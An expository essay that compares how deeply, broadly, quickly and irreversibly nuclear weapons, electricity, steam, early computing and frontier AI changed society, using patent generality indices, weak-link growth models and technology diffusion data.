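# Depth and Breadth in Transformative Technology: Nuclear Weapons, Information Technology and Frontier AI Compared

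## What it means to call a technology transformative

A transformative technology changes some part of human life in a way that people cannot practically reverse. Writers commonly apply the term to technologies as different as the atomic bomb and the office computer. The atomic bomb changed war between great powers but left the way most people farm, shop, teach or keep accounts much as it was. The office computer changed almost everything a little, including how people ran payrolls, wrote letters, booked flights and kept stock lists.

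Four properties, which together make up a technology's profile, help to tell such cases apart. Depth is how much a technology changes a domain it reaches, where a domain is a part of social or economic life such as warfare, medicine or office work. Breadth is how many domains it changes, weighted by their importance. Speed is how quickly the change arrives. Irreversibility is how hard it would be to undo the change. No field has adopted this scheme as a standard. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) contains the closest published version, which uses breadth, magnitude and irreversibility and leaves speed for later research.

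### Definitions that grew up around AI

Most work on defining "transformative" concerns artificial intelligence (AI), and much of it starts from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), a post for a grant-making foundation. The post defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition draws on Karnofsky's view that a cause's importance depends on how many people it affects and how deeply. A change would probably have to be large on both counts to qualify.

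Karnofsky concedes that the definition "leaves a great deal of room for judgment" and adds a more detailed one, which AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then drives such a transition. It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of a human worker, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or accounted for more than half of world wages in 2016. Or an AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could drive the transition itself. Karnofsky notes that neither definition strictly implies the other. A system could pass the wage test before any employer had bought it, whereas nobody could apply the first definition until the transition was under way. This is the difference between potential effects (what a technology could do if people used it or developed it further) and realised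 effects (what it has done so far), and much confusion about AI comes from conflating the two.

An AI can also have broad effects without having broad abilities. One of Karnofsky's examples is a system that can read scientific papers, form hypotheses and design experiments, and that speeds up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if it is bad at other things. The number of tasks an AI can do is therefore a poor guide to how broad a change it causes.

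The foundation, Open Philanthropy, later published a note saying that people who read the definition usually pictured something much smaller than it describes, along the lines of a "4th industrial revolution". The note charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. The third is the usual name for the spread of electronics and computers, so by that standard early information technology (computers and computer networks from the 1950s to about the mid-1990s) was not transformative.

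In *AI Governance*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford, Dafoe (2018) sets a lower bar, calling advanced AI transformative if it could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. A footnote places this definition between a stronger use of the word, for "revolutionary impacts" on the scale Karnofsky had in mind, and a weaker one, for the mundane reorganisation of industries. Dafoe prefers the middle definition partly because large changes can have unimpressive beginnings. The first domesticated plants and the first steam engines, for example, would not have looked revolutionary to most people. Dafoe admits that this definition may distract researchers from the largest effects.

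The "or" in Dafoe's definition matters when comparing technologies. A weapon that rearranged power among states but did nothing for wealth would qualify under Dafoe's definition and probably fail under Karnofsky's. Dafoe's comparison of AI with earlier technologies fits this reading. Dafoe writes that AI might change the world as much as "the nuclear revolution or even the industrial revolution", and "even" suggests that Dafoe considers the industrial revolution the larger change. The definition does not specify how much change counts as radical, a complaint that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone make.

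Later writers have added many more definitions. Maas (2023), in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and sorted them by whether they describe a system's form, the route to building it, its effects on society or its critical capabilities. Transformative AI belongs to the group concerned with effects. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Transformative AI* also ties the term to consequences, in contrast to "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence", which refer to abilities. Yet the definitions of transformative AI in Maas's collection differ widely. One requires a tenfold acceleration in the growth of the world economy. Another requires only significant effects that are hard to reverse. A third covers any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, regardless of its effects.

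Several of these definitions rely on a historical comparison. Maas acknowledges that precedents give the debate some empirical grounding, but warns that the analogies may not hold. Maas also objects that people may be able to judge whether a system was transformative only after it has spread through the economy. This second objection is much weaker for nuclear weapons and early computers, because decades of evidence are available, but it still applies to AI.

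### General-purpose technologies

Economists were calling broad technologies "general-purpose technologies" well before AI researchers wanted a term for them. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's 1995 paper *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* brought the idea into growth theory, where most models had until then treated technology as a single number in an equation for total output. A general-purpose technology has much room to improve, many uses across the economy and many spillovers, which are benefits and opportunities for people other than its inventors and sellers. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, the factory system, electricity, chemical engineering, semiconductors, digital technology and the internet as historical examples.

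A fuller account comes from Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, who name six identifying characteristics:

- The technology evolves together with a cluster of supporting technologies, as when engineers use computers to design the chips for better computers.
- It makes possible a stream of later inventions that are not part of it.
- Some of those inventions go on to change economic, social or political structures.
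- It has no close substitutes.
- It has a wide array of applications.
- It starts out crude, often with few uses, and grows more complex.

Their account of electricity shows how these work together. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from one central drive shaft, so the machines that used the most power had to stand near it. Once each machine had its own electric motor, managers could arrange them in the order of the work. Along with better machine tools, this prepared the way for Ford's assembly line. The family cars it mass-produced helped to create the suburb, which nobody who installed an early dynamo had planned.

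For Bekar and colleagues, a technology can be general-purpose to a greater or lesser degree, and its status can change over time. The electronic computer clearly became a general-purpose technology between 1950 and 1990, but exactly when is open to argument.

Nuclear weapons are not general-purpose technologies, because few industries use them or build on them. Having a single use would not by itself exclude them, since Bekar and colleagues include the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship, each of which had one generic use that mattered across most of the economy. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also use breadth to distinguish nuclear power from electricity, which changed almost every aspect of life, while nuclear power stayed within a few domains such as infrastructure and the military. Opinions differ on nuclear technologies more broadly. In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*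 (2006), the economist Vernon Ruttan counted nuclear energy among six general-purpose technologies whose development owed much to military procurement.

A general-purpose technology does not necessarily have deep effects, and technologies outside the class can still be important. Lasers meet all six criteria, with uses in astronomy, shops and hospitals, but Bekar and colleagues find that they caused none of the economy-wide disruption that most general-purpose technologies bring, because they fitted into the existing economy. They therefore want economists to define the class by technical characteristics and treat effects on the wider economy as a separate question. Dafoe (2022) writes that the changes from AI, as a general-purpose technology, will be "broad, deep, and hard to foresee". Being general-purpose implies that the changes will be broad, but the claim that they will be deep needs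 separate evidence.

### A ladder with three rungs

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone try to combine the economists' idea with the AI definitions. They argue that the common feature of all transformative change is that no motivated group could reverse it in practice. From this they distinguish three levels of transformative AI, and a technology qualifies for each level if it has the potential to cause the change.

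Narrowly transformative AI would change one domain or sector, such as education, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI, with no qualifier, would change most important aspects of life and society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. One sign of it would be a widespread rise in productivity. Radically transformative AI would also radically shift the measures of human progress and well-being, or reverse social trends that people had thought permanent. Its precedents are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, though Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that there is no clear evidence that any single technology produced either one.

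This scale works well for its original purpose, which was to stop researchers and policymakers from talking past each other about AI. As a general classification of technologies, it is flawed because it combines two quantities. The step from the first level to the second adds breadth, and the step from the second to the third adds magnitude, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call extremity. They acknowledge in a footnote that breadth and extremity often go together, that exceptions may exist, and that they kept to examples where the two vary together "for pragmatic reasons".

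But the exceptions are the cases at issue, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone have no level for change that is broad but shallow. Suppose a technology slightly alters every office, shop and bank. It is too broad for the first level. It might just qualify for the second, because they do not require a general-purpose technology to shift the measures of well-being. It would then be classed with electricity, whose removal, by their own account, would now very likely cause catastrophic loss of life.

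The bottom rung is also a problem because it places nuclear weapons below the internal combustion engine, and a reader could easily conclude that nuclear weapons changed less. Perhaps they did in total, but that is much harder to believe about war between great powers. The ladder cannot represent both judgments, and neither can any other scale that gives a technology one number for its total impact.

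### Depth and breadth as a grid

The solution is to treat depth and breadth as separate axes, which requires one change to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's terms. Their "extremity" is the magnitude of change in society as a whole, so a small change in every domain and a huge change in one could both appear as the same movement in gross domestic product. Assessing depth one domain at a time distinguishes these two cases.

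| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | Nuclear weapons (hypothesis) | Electricity; the clusters of technologies behind the agricultural and industrial revolutions |
| Shallow | Most inventions, such as the electric can opener | Early information technology (hypothesis); lasers |

Technologies vary continuously in both depth and breadth, and where the lines fall depends on how each is measured. The two entries marked as hypotheses are common claims that may be wrong. The claim about nuclear weapons would be wrong if they had changed a great deal outside war and diplomacy, or had changed war less than people suppose. The claim about early information technology would be wrong if computers had remade whole domains before the mid-1990s. The computer was a general-purpose technology by 1990, but this does not settle the question, because lasers are also a general-purpose technology.

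Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is harder to classify, partly because it keeps changing. "General-purpose" here means that people can use the models for many kinds of task. It does not imply that the models are a general-purpose technology in the economists' sense.

Maas records two other ways to draw the boundary. One is a threshold of computing power used in training, for example 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A regulator can state such a threshold precisely, but computing power is an unstable proxy for what a model can do. The other is a list of dangerous capabilities, such as designing chemical weapons or evading human control. Such a list may suit a safety law, but it would make a comparison of technologies close to circular, because selecting the AI models that most resemble weapons would guarantee that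 a resemblance is found.

If the frontier is defined by relative capability, a model that once led the field drops out of the category when newer models overtake it, even if people still use it. Maas warns that a law tied to this moving frontier could fail to cover older models that can still do serious harm. Because the models in the category change, any profile of frontier AI used for classification needs a date.

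The comparison also depends on what counts as a single technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI may be less a single technology than a method that yields a cluster of them, including language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. A cluster has more ways to affect society broadly than one kind of weapon does. Some of the difference in breadth between frontier AI and nuclear weapons therefore comes from how people define "a technology" rather than from the effects themselves.

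## How depth and breadth are defined and measured

Depth and breadth are easy to define but hard to measure. People use "deep" for several different kinds of change, and any count of domains depends on how they are divided. Economists can multiply depth by breadth to get a single figure for total output, but that figure doesn't show how much each contributed, and it becomes unreliable when the improvement is very large.

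### Three meanings of depth

Engineers who call a technology deep usually mean that it does something far better than anything before it (capability depth). Historians are more likely to mean that it changes how people in some domain live, work or fight (social depth). Writers who study change over centuries may mean that it altered long-run trends in income or health, an aggregate effect close to what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call extremity. Used alone, the word "depth" best fits social depth within a single domain. The history of three technologies shows why it helps to distinguish these meanings.

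The contraceptive pill was a large technical advance. *The Power of the Pill* (Goldin and Katz, 2002) compares contraceptive methods by the chance of pregnancy in a year of use. With perfect use, the chance is 0.1% for the pill, 3% for the condom and 6% for the diaphragm. With typical use, it is 3%, 12% and 20%. The diaphragm's risk is therefore 60 times the pill's with perfect use but only about seven times with typical use. Even capability depth depends on test conditions, and the typical figures are closer to what most users experience.

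The pill's social depth can be measured by changes in women's professional training and age at marriage. In the United States, women made up 10% of first-year law students in 1970 and 36% in 1980. Almost half of the female college graduates born in 1950 married before age 23, compared with fewer than 30% of those born in 1957. Goldin and Katz argue that the pill contributed to both changes. A woman starting long professional training no longer had to choose between abstinence and a serious risk of pregnancy. And because other people were also marrying later, more potential partners were still single if she waited.

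The pill spread at about the same time as feminism, legal abortion and laws against discrimination, so timing alone is weak evidence of its effect. Goldin and Katz therefore compared women by state and year of birth, because some states let young unmarried women obtain the pill earlier than others did. The comparison is good evidence that the pill had an effect, but not that it caused the whole rise from 10% to 36%. Changes in careers and marriages also do not show how much the pill added to national income, if anything, since a technology can transform family life without visibly affecting economic growth.

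Large gains in the capability of steam engines had little aggregate effect for decades. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that the coal an engine burned for a given amount of power fell from about 30 pounds with the early Newcomen engines to 12.5 with James Watt's engine, 5 with the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 by the early twentieth. Yet stationary steam engines added very little to British productivity growth before 1830, and their contribution was modest even at its peak.

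The reason is that few people used them. By 1830 steam had only just come to supply as much power as water, and engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital stock. In 1870 mining and cotton textiles still accounted for almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services outside transport hardly used it. Even in textiles, inventors had developed all the major advances in machinery for other sources of power, according to the historian Nick von Tunzelmann, whom Crafts cites.

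Crafts's figures leave out spillovers, such as gains from reorganising production around the new engines. These were probably negligible before 1850. Later they may have been large, because better engines gave a smoother flow of power and helped manufacturers to concentrate in large plants and industrial towns. Counting them would raise steam's total contribution and probably strengthen the finding that its main effect came late.

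The meanings differ in another way for electricity. An electric motor turns a machine much as a steam-driven shaft does, but the large change came from new factory layouts. Crafts dates electricity's main boost to American growth to about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judge that even then, despite its effects on daily life, electricity did not by itself shift the measures of human well-being as the industrial revolution had.

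Aggregate effects also need a baseline, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define extremity relative to the period. Total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital, grew by about 0.3% a year in Britain between 1780 and 1830. A technology that added another 0.3 percentage points would have doubled that rate. The same addition would have raised TFP growth in American private business, which has averaged 1.2% a year since 1950, by only a quarter.

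### Realised and potential effects

Each kind of depth can be realised or potential. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone defined their levels by potential because nobody can be certain in advance how much change a system will bring. That makes sense for planning, but it is a poor basis for comparing a new technology with an old one, because the old one's effects are on record while the new one's are mostly forecasts.

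A technology's potential can go unrealised because people are not using what already exists. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960, and by 1965, 41% of married women under 30 who used contraception were taking it. But until the late 1960s, no state allowed a doctor to prescribe it to an unmarried minor without her parents' consent, and the age of majority was usually 21. By 1972 most states had lowered that age to 18, and use among single women rose quickly. Legislators and judges closed the gap between the pill's potential and realised effects without any improvement in the drug.

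Steam, by contrast, was still an unfinished technology in 1800. Buying more of Watt's engines would not have given mill owners the full benefits of steam, because a low-pressure engine was often more expensive to run than a water wheel. Engineers first had to learn to build safe high-pressure boilers. "Potential" here means what steam could do after decades of further invention.

This second kind of potential is much harder to estimate. A researcher can estimate what would happen if everybody used an existing device by studying the people who already use it, but estimating what would happen if the device became much better also requires predicting inventions. Almost any technology has enormous potential if the forecaster assumes enough inventions, so forecasters need to state how much further development they are assuming.

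Political choices matter too. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of mass surveillance. When they wrote, they thought a well-funded government could already carry it out, but that whether it permanently changed a state's power to suppress dissent would depend more on politics than on technical progress.

An unused capability may also have realised effects, because people respond to what others could do. A government that avoids a war because it fears an enemy's weapon has changed its behaviour, even if the enemy never fires it. Counting only actual uses of a technology would miss such effects.

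### Breadth and the division of domains

When breadth is measured by counting domains, the result depends on how the domains are listed. A scanner that completely changed the work of radiologists and affected nobody else would be deep and narrow on a list that includes radiology. On a list that has only "medicine", the same scanner would look broader and shallower, because it would have slightly changed one of the largest domains in the economy.

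How domains are divided can move a technology from one corner of a depth-and-breadth grid towards another. No division is correct for all purposes, but a researcher can apply the same list of domains to every technology in a comparison, then check whether the ranking holds when some domains are merged or split. For example, the finding that nuclear weapons are narrow is weak if it holds only when "war" is listed as a single domain.

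Weighting the domains by importance raises a similar problem. Defence would count for little in most countries in peacetime if domains were weighted by their share of output, but war might rank near the top if they were weighted by potential harm. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone require their middle level of AI to affect "most important aspects of life and society" but don't list or weight those aspects. Their definition works for clear cases such as electricity but doesn't settle doubtful ones.

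### A patent index of generality

Patent records offer one way to put a number on breadth. When a new patent builds on an earlier one, it cites it, and patent offices sort patents into technical fields. If later patents from many fields cite an invention, it has probably been useful in many places. Trajtenberg, Henderson and Jaffe (1997), in *University Versus Corporate Patents*, used this idea to measure an invention's "generality". The standard formula is

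Generality = 1 − Σs²

where s is the share of a patent's citations that come from a given field, and Σ means adding up the squares of those shares over all fields.

A hypothetical patent has ten citations, five from chemistry, three from electronics and two from medicine. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their squares add up to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the patent's generality is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. This score is the chance that two citations drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, come from different fields. It would be 0 if all ten citations came from chemistry and 0.9 if each came from a different field.

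The plain formula tends to understate the generality of a patent with few citations, because a few citations can cover only a few fields. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, correct for this by multiplying the score by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of citations. In the example, the corrected score is 0.62 × 10/9, or about 0.69. This is the chance that two citations come from different fields when they are drawn at random without putting the first one back.

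The score still depends on how domains are divided. If the patent office merged chemistry and medicine into one field, the shares would become 0.7 and 0.3, and the uncorrected score would fall from 0.62 to 0.42. If it instead split chemistry into five fields, with one of the five chemistry citations in each, the score would rise to 0.82, even though nobody had used the invention differently.

Hall and Trajtenberg calculated generality for the 780 most cited of nearly three million US patents granted between 1967 and 1999, using five classification systems with between 36 and about 1,200 categories. Scores from some of these systems were only weakly correlated with each other. Chemical patents generally ranked highest, partly because the US system divides chemistry into many closely related classes while giving some areas of physics only one.

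They had more success when they combined several measures. They looked for patents that scored in the top fifth for their own generality, for the generality of the patents citing them and for the growth of their field. Twenty patents met all three criteria under at least one classification, and 18 of them concerned information and communication technology. But when they classified patents by industry, the software and internet patents no longer met the criteria. Their table for matching patents to industries relied on Canadian patents from 1990 to 1993, when few software or internet patents existed.

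Even with a perfect classification, the index would leave out a good deal:

- Inventions that nobody patents never enter the data. Secret weapons designs are an obvious case.
- The formula treats all fields as equally far apart, so a step from one branch of optics to another counts as much as a step from optics to surgery. Hall and Trajtenberg suggest giving less weight to citations between fields that often cite each other.
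- It takes no account of a field's importance.
- Citations come from later inventors. A product that millions of people use, but few inventors build on, can score low.

Firms also patent for strategic reasons. Hall and Trajtenberg note that from the mid-1980s some semiconductor companies built up large collections of patents to defend themselves in court and bargain over licences, which could have increased citations without a matching increase in technical influence.

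Results can also depend on what is counted as part of the technology. *AI Technological Trajectories in Patent Data* compares four ways of deciding which patents concern AI. The resulting sets range from about 60,000 to 600,000 patents and overlap in only 1.36%. All four show signs of a general-purpose technology, but estimates of AI's growth and impact may depend on which method is used.

The index measures how widely citations are spread across fields, but it does not measure depth. A minor improvement to a screw and a new source of power could receive the same score if their citations came from the same mix of fields.

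### Multiplying depth by breadth

Economists estimate an improvement's effect on total output by combining its size with the share of the economy it reaches, usually using Hulten's theorem. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies a version in which the gain in output is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks, with each task weighted by its cost.

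Suppose firms spend £1 of every £100 of their costs on one task, and a new machine cuts the cost of that task by 90%. They save 90p and can use the freed labour and materials to produce something else, so total output can rise by about 0.9%.

Suppose that a different machine saves only 3%, but on tasks that make up £30 of every £100. The saving is again 90p, and output again rises by about 0.9%. The first machine might eliminate an entire occupation, while the second would make many people's work slightly easier, and some of them might not notice. Depth and breadth cannot be recovered from their product alone, so national output figures would show how much richer the country had become but not whether the technology was deep and narrow or shallow and broad.

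Crafts's estimate for stationary steam engines uses the same arithmetic. Adjusted for inflation, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 in 1870 to £4.0 in 1910, a saving of £3.9, or 49%. Britain had 9.659 million horsepower in use in 1910, so the total saving was about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of gross domestic product (GDP). At the 1870 price, that much power would have cost about 3.7% of GDP, and 49% of 3.7% is about 1.8%. Spread over 40 years, the gain was only about 0.05% a year because power was a small part of national costs, even though its price had roughly halved.

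Crafts calls this kind of estimate a "social saving". It probably overstates the benefit a little, because people would have used less power at the old price. It also cannot measure how much slower the economy would have grown without steam. Investors would have put their money into something else, perhaps better water wheels or more canals, and nobody knows how well those would have done.

### Weak links

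Hulten's theorem applies to small changes. For large ones, the result can depend on whether the improvement is expressed as a cost saving or a productivity gain. A 90% cost saving is equivalent to a tenfold rise in productivity, or a gain of 900%. Multiplied by a 1% share of the economy, the cost saving gives 0.9% and the productivity gain gives 9%. The choice hardly matters for a small improvement, since a 3% cost saving is a productivity gain of 3.1%. For a task that becomes free, the saving is 100% but the productivity gain is infinite.

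Which description is more accurate depends on whether extra output from one task can make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is one half, a 10% rise in the relative price of a task leads producers to use only about 5% less of it relative to other tasks. When σ is below one, tasks are complements, and the scarce ones are weak links that limit total output however much a firm has of the others. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, points out that desktop computer users now have 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

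Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a formula for the gain when a task becomes free. The algebra is short if σ is one half. Let Y be total output, X the output of the task that a machine will take over, and Z the output of all other tasks. Then

1/Y = a/X + b/Z

where a and b are constants that reflect how much of each the economy needs. Travel times work in much the same way, since the time for a whole journey is the sum of the times for its parts.

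In a competitive market, a task's share of total costs equals the percentage by which total output would rise if the task's output rose by 1%. Here that share is s = aY/X. Multiplying the first equation by Y gives 1 = aY/X + bY/Z, so the share of all other tasks is 1 − s = bY/Z.

Now let the machine perform the task without limit and at no cost. X becomes infinite and a/X falls to zero. If Z stays the same, the new level of output, Y′, satisfies 1/Y′ = b/Z, so Y′ = Z/b. Dividing by the old level gives

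Y′/Y = Z/(bY) = 1/(1 − s)

Infinite productivity in a task that accounts for 2% of costs multiplies output by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2%. If the tasks account for 50% of costs, the multiplier is 1/0.5, so output doubles.

The same steps show that if the cost of the task falls by only a fraction c, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − sc). The 90% saving on 1% of the economy and the 3% saving on 30% of it both give 1/0.991, a gain of 0.91%, which is close to the 0.9% predicted by the simple product. The product fails for the task with a 50% share, where it predicts a gain of 50% and the formula gives 100%. Using the productivity gain instead of the cost saving would have been far worse, because it would have predicted an infinite gain whenever a task became free.

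For other values of σ, Jones and Tonetti raise 1/(1 − s) to the power σ/(1 − σ). The results vary a good deal:

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Gain from making 2% of costs free | Gain from making 50% of costs free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 700% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Nobody knows the precise value of σ. Jones and Tonetti used a baseline of 0.5 in the January 2026 slides for *Past Automation and Future AI* and 0.3 in the March paper. As long as σ is well below one, the choice makes little difference in absolute terms for a task with a small share of costs, but it makes a very large difference for tasks that make up half the economy.

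The formula also makes the strong assumption that the output of every other task stays fixed, when a machine that takes over a task frees the people and equipment that used to do it. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and work equally well there, Z would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and so would output, on top of the gain the formula already gives. With σ at one half, perfecting the 2% task would then raise output by about 4%, which is still modest, and output in the 50% case would quadruple. Real economies probably fall somewhere between these two assumptions, because some people retrain easily and others do not.

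Jones and Tonetti find a historical counterpart to this result. They find that if no further tasks had passed from people to machines in American private business after 1950, while the machines already in use kept improving as fast as they really did, at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Most of the benefit of better machines therefore came from using them for more tasks.

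The exact percentage is not very reliable. Jones and Tonetti had no direct record of how many tasks firms had automated, so they asked ChatGPT to estimate it, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between the yearly improvement of machines and of workers falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and most of the calculated effect disappears. The loss is at least 57% with σ at 0.1 and the original automation rate. The general argument does not depend on these estimates, because it follows from tasks being complements.

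Depth in one task thus becomes depth for society only if the technology also gains breadth, and the effect on output is far from proportional to that breadth. With σ at one half and other tasks fixed, output doubles if the tasks that make up half of all costs become free. It rises tenfold if the share is 90% and twentyfold if it is 95%. Removing the last few weak links adds more output than removing all the earlier ones together, so a technology that spreads steadily could have small aggregate effects for a long time and very large ones near the end.

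This rule still applies to a technology that speeds up research. Research could improve every other activity by producing new ideas, which the simple formula leaves out, but an invention made in a laboratory still has to reach farms, hospitals or building sites before it changes output there. Research can therefore lead to breadth, and how quickly it does so depends on how many of the remaining weak links the new ideas can remove.

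### What output figures leave out

Weak links also mean that losing a task can do far more harm than improving it does good. In the equation above, a free and unlimited supply of a task with a 2% share raises output by only 2%. If the task stops and nothing can replace it, X and total output both fall to zero. Real economies have stocks and substitutes, so the collapse would rarely be complete, but the asymmetry remains. A technology too narrow to make a society much richer can therefore still do it great harm. Jones argues for this reason that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up its risks, since someone who used it to attack the financial system would need to break only one link.

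Output figures record what people produced, so harm does not appear in them until it occurs. Suppose a country faces a 2% chance each year of a war that would destroy half of that year's output. Its average yearly loss is 1% of output. A new weapon then lowers the chance of war to 1%, but a war would now destroy all of the year's output. The average loss is still 1%. In each year of peace, the national accounts show only the money spent on the weapons, which statisticians count as part of GDP.

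Other changes do not appear in the accounts because they concern what people may do or think it right to do. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) mentions machines that keep the heart and lungs of brain-dead patients working. These machines made organ donation easier and changed how doctors and patients thought about the ethics of ending life. Health statistics might include the value of the extra transplants, but they would not include the change in moral views.

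Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone widen the range of measures somewhat by charting the world's war-making capacity alongside its GDP over about four thousand years. Both rise sharply with the industrial revolution. But war-making capacity measures how much force states could use, and states may become less willing to fight as that force grows. A historian judging how deeply a weapon has changed war therefore needs separate estimates of how likely war has become and how bad it would be.

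## Speed and irreversibility

Speed and irreversibility are hard to define because a technology can be fast by one measure and slow by another, and because "undoing" it can mean several things.

### Three clocks

A technology's speed can be measured over three periods: from discovery to first use, from first use to wide adoption, and from adoption to full effect. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima less than seven years later. Electric motors took much longer to reach their first serious use. Michael Faraday made a current-carrying wire rotate around a magnet in 1821, but factories probably did not use electricity to drive machinery until 1883.

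The electrification of American factories after 1883 shows how far apart the other two clocks can be. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, by the economic historian Paul David (1990), made this episode famous by using it to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) gives the engineering history. Around 1900, steam engines still supplied about 80% of the power that drove factory machines. Electricity overtook steam by 1920, and in 1929 electric motors supplied about 78%. Electric motors therefore took more than 35 years to go from first use to supplying most factory power.

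Productivity growth sped up later still. Devine reproduces figures showing that output per hour in American manufacturing rose by 28% from 1899 to 1919, and by 72% in the next ten years. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find the same break in total factor productivity, which grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a series of unrelated inventions.

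The delay came from how owners first used the motor. Most replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. Later, owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. Giving every machine its own motor finally let them remove the overhead shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings and alter one department without stopping the whole plant. Few owners wanted to scrap a working factory, so the new layouts spread mainly when firms built new plants in the 1920s.

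Electricity's share of power did not show any of this. A mill with one huge motor and a factory with hundreds of small ones could have the same share, although only the factory had made the change that mattered. The two later clocks also overlapped, since electricity's share rose from just over 50% to nearly 80% during the same decade as the productivity surge.

Electricity was also not the only cause of the surge. David and Wright point out that mass immigration from Europe had ended, and that industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices in general, than a decade earlier. Employers chose workers more carefully and kept them longer, which suited plants where one mistake could interrupt a continuous flow of work. An engineer in 1900 who understood the motor perfectly could not have predicted when it would have its full effect, because the timing depended partly on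 a war and on immigration law.

### How long technologies take to reach countries

Economists have also estimated how long technologies take to spread around the world. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, based on 15 technologies in 166 countries. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) puts the average at 42 years for 25 technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended the data to 31 technologies, including solar power and mobile networks, and found an average of 41 years.

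These adoption lags are estimates, because for many countries nobody recorded when a technology first arrived. The economists infer the date from the shape of the growth curve. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's output in a country depends partly on

ln(t − τ − D)

where t is the current year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The expression in brackets is the number of years the country has had the technology. Take a technology invented in 1900 and observed in 1950. In a country with a lag of 10 years, it has been in use for 40 years, and one more year raises the logarithm by ln(41/40), or about 0.025. In a country with a lag of 40 years, it has been in use for 10, and one more year adds ln(11/10), or about 0.095. This part of growth is almost four times as fast in the late adopter, so a curve that still bends sharply indicates a recent arrival. How heavily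 a country uses the technology moves the whole curve up or down without changing how it bends, which allows the economists to estimate arrival and intensity separately.

| Technology | Year counted as its invention | Average adoption lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
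| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Part of the apparent acceleration in the spread of technologies in Fink and colleagues' estimates comes from the start dates they chose. They date solar power from a silicon cell at Bell Laboratories, decades before solar electricity was cheap, but date 4G from a commercial launch in Norway, which leaves out its years of development. The 4G data also end in 2023, so the longest possible lag is 14 years, and countries that had not adopted 4G by then are left out of the average. The 4G figures count people who live within range of a network, whether or not they use it.

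Even so, the acceleration is probably real, because lags also fell among technologies invented before 1990, by about 0.9% for each later year of invention. But after a technology arrives, developing economies use it on average only about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. The figure is about 44% for the internet and about 28% for telephones.

### Whether speed belongs in the definition

A technology does not have to act quickly to count as transformative. The agricultural revolution is one of the two precedents that Karnofsky used to define transformative AI, and it took thousands of years. People in south-west Asia began to farm more than 10,000 years ago, but farming did not reach Britain until about 4000 BC. The change was too gradual for any farmer living through it to notice.

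In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) similarly argues from the history of electricity and computers that a new technological system's eventual breadth and depth show how revolutionary it is better than its pace does. David reasons that a broad and deep change needs new buildings, skills, laws, forms of organisation and habits of mind, which people usually take decades to put in place. On this view, slowness is often a sign of a large change, so speed is better used to describe a transformative technology than to decide whether it is one.

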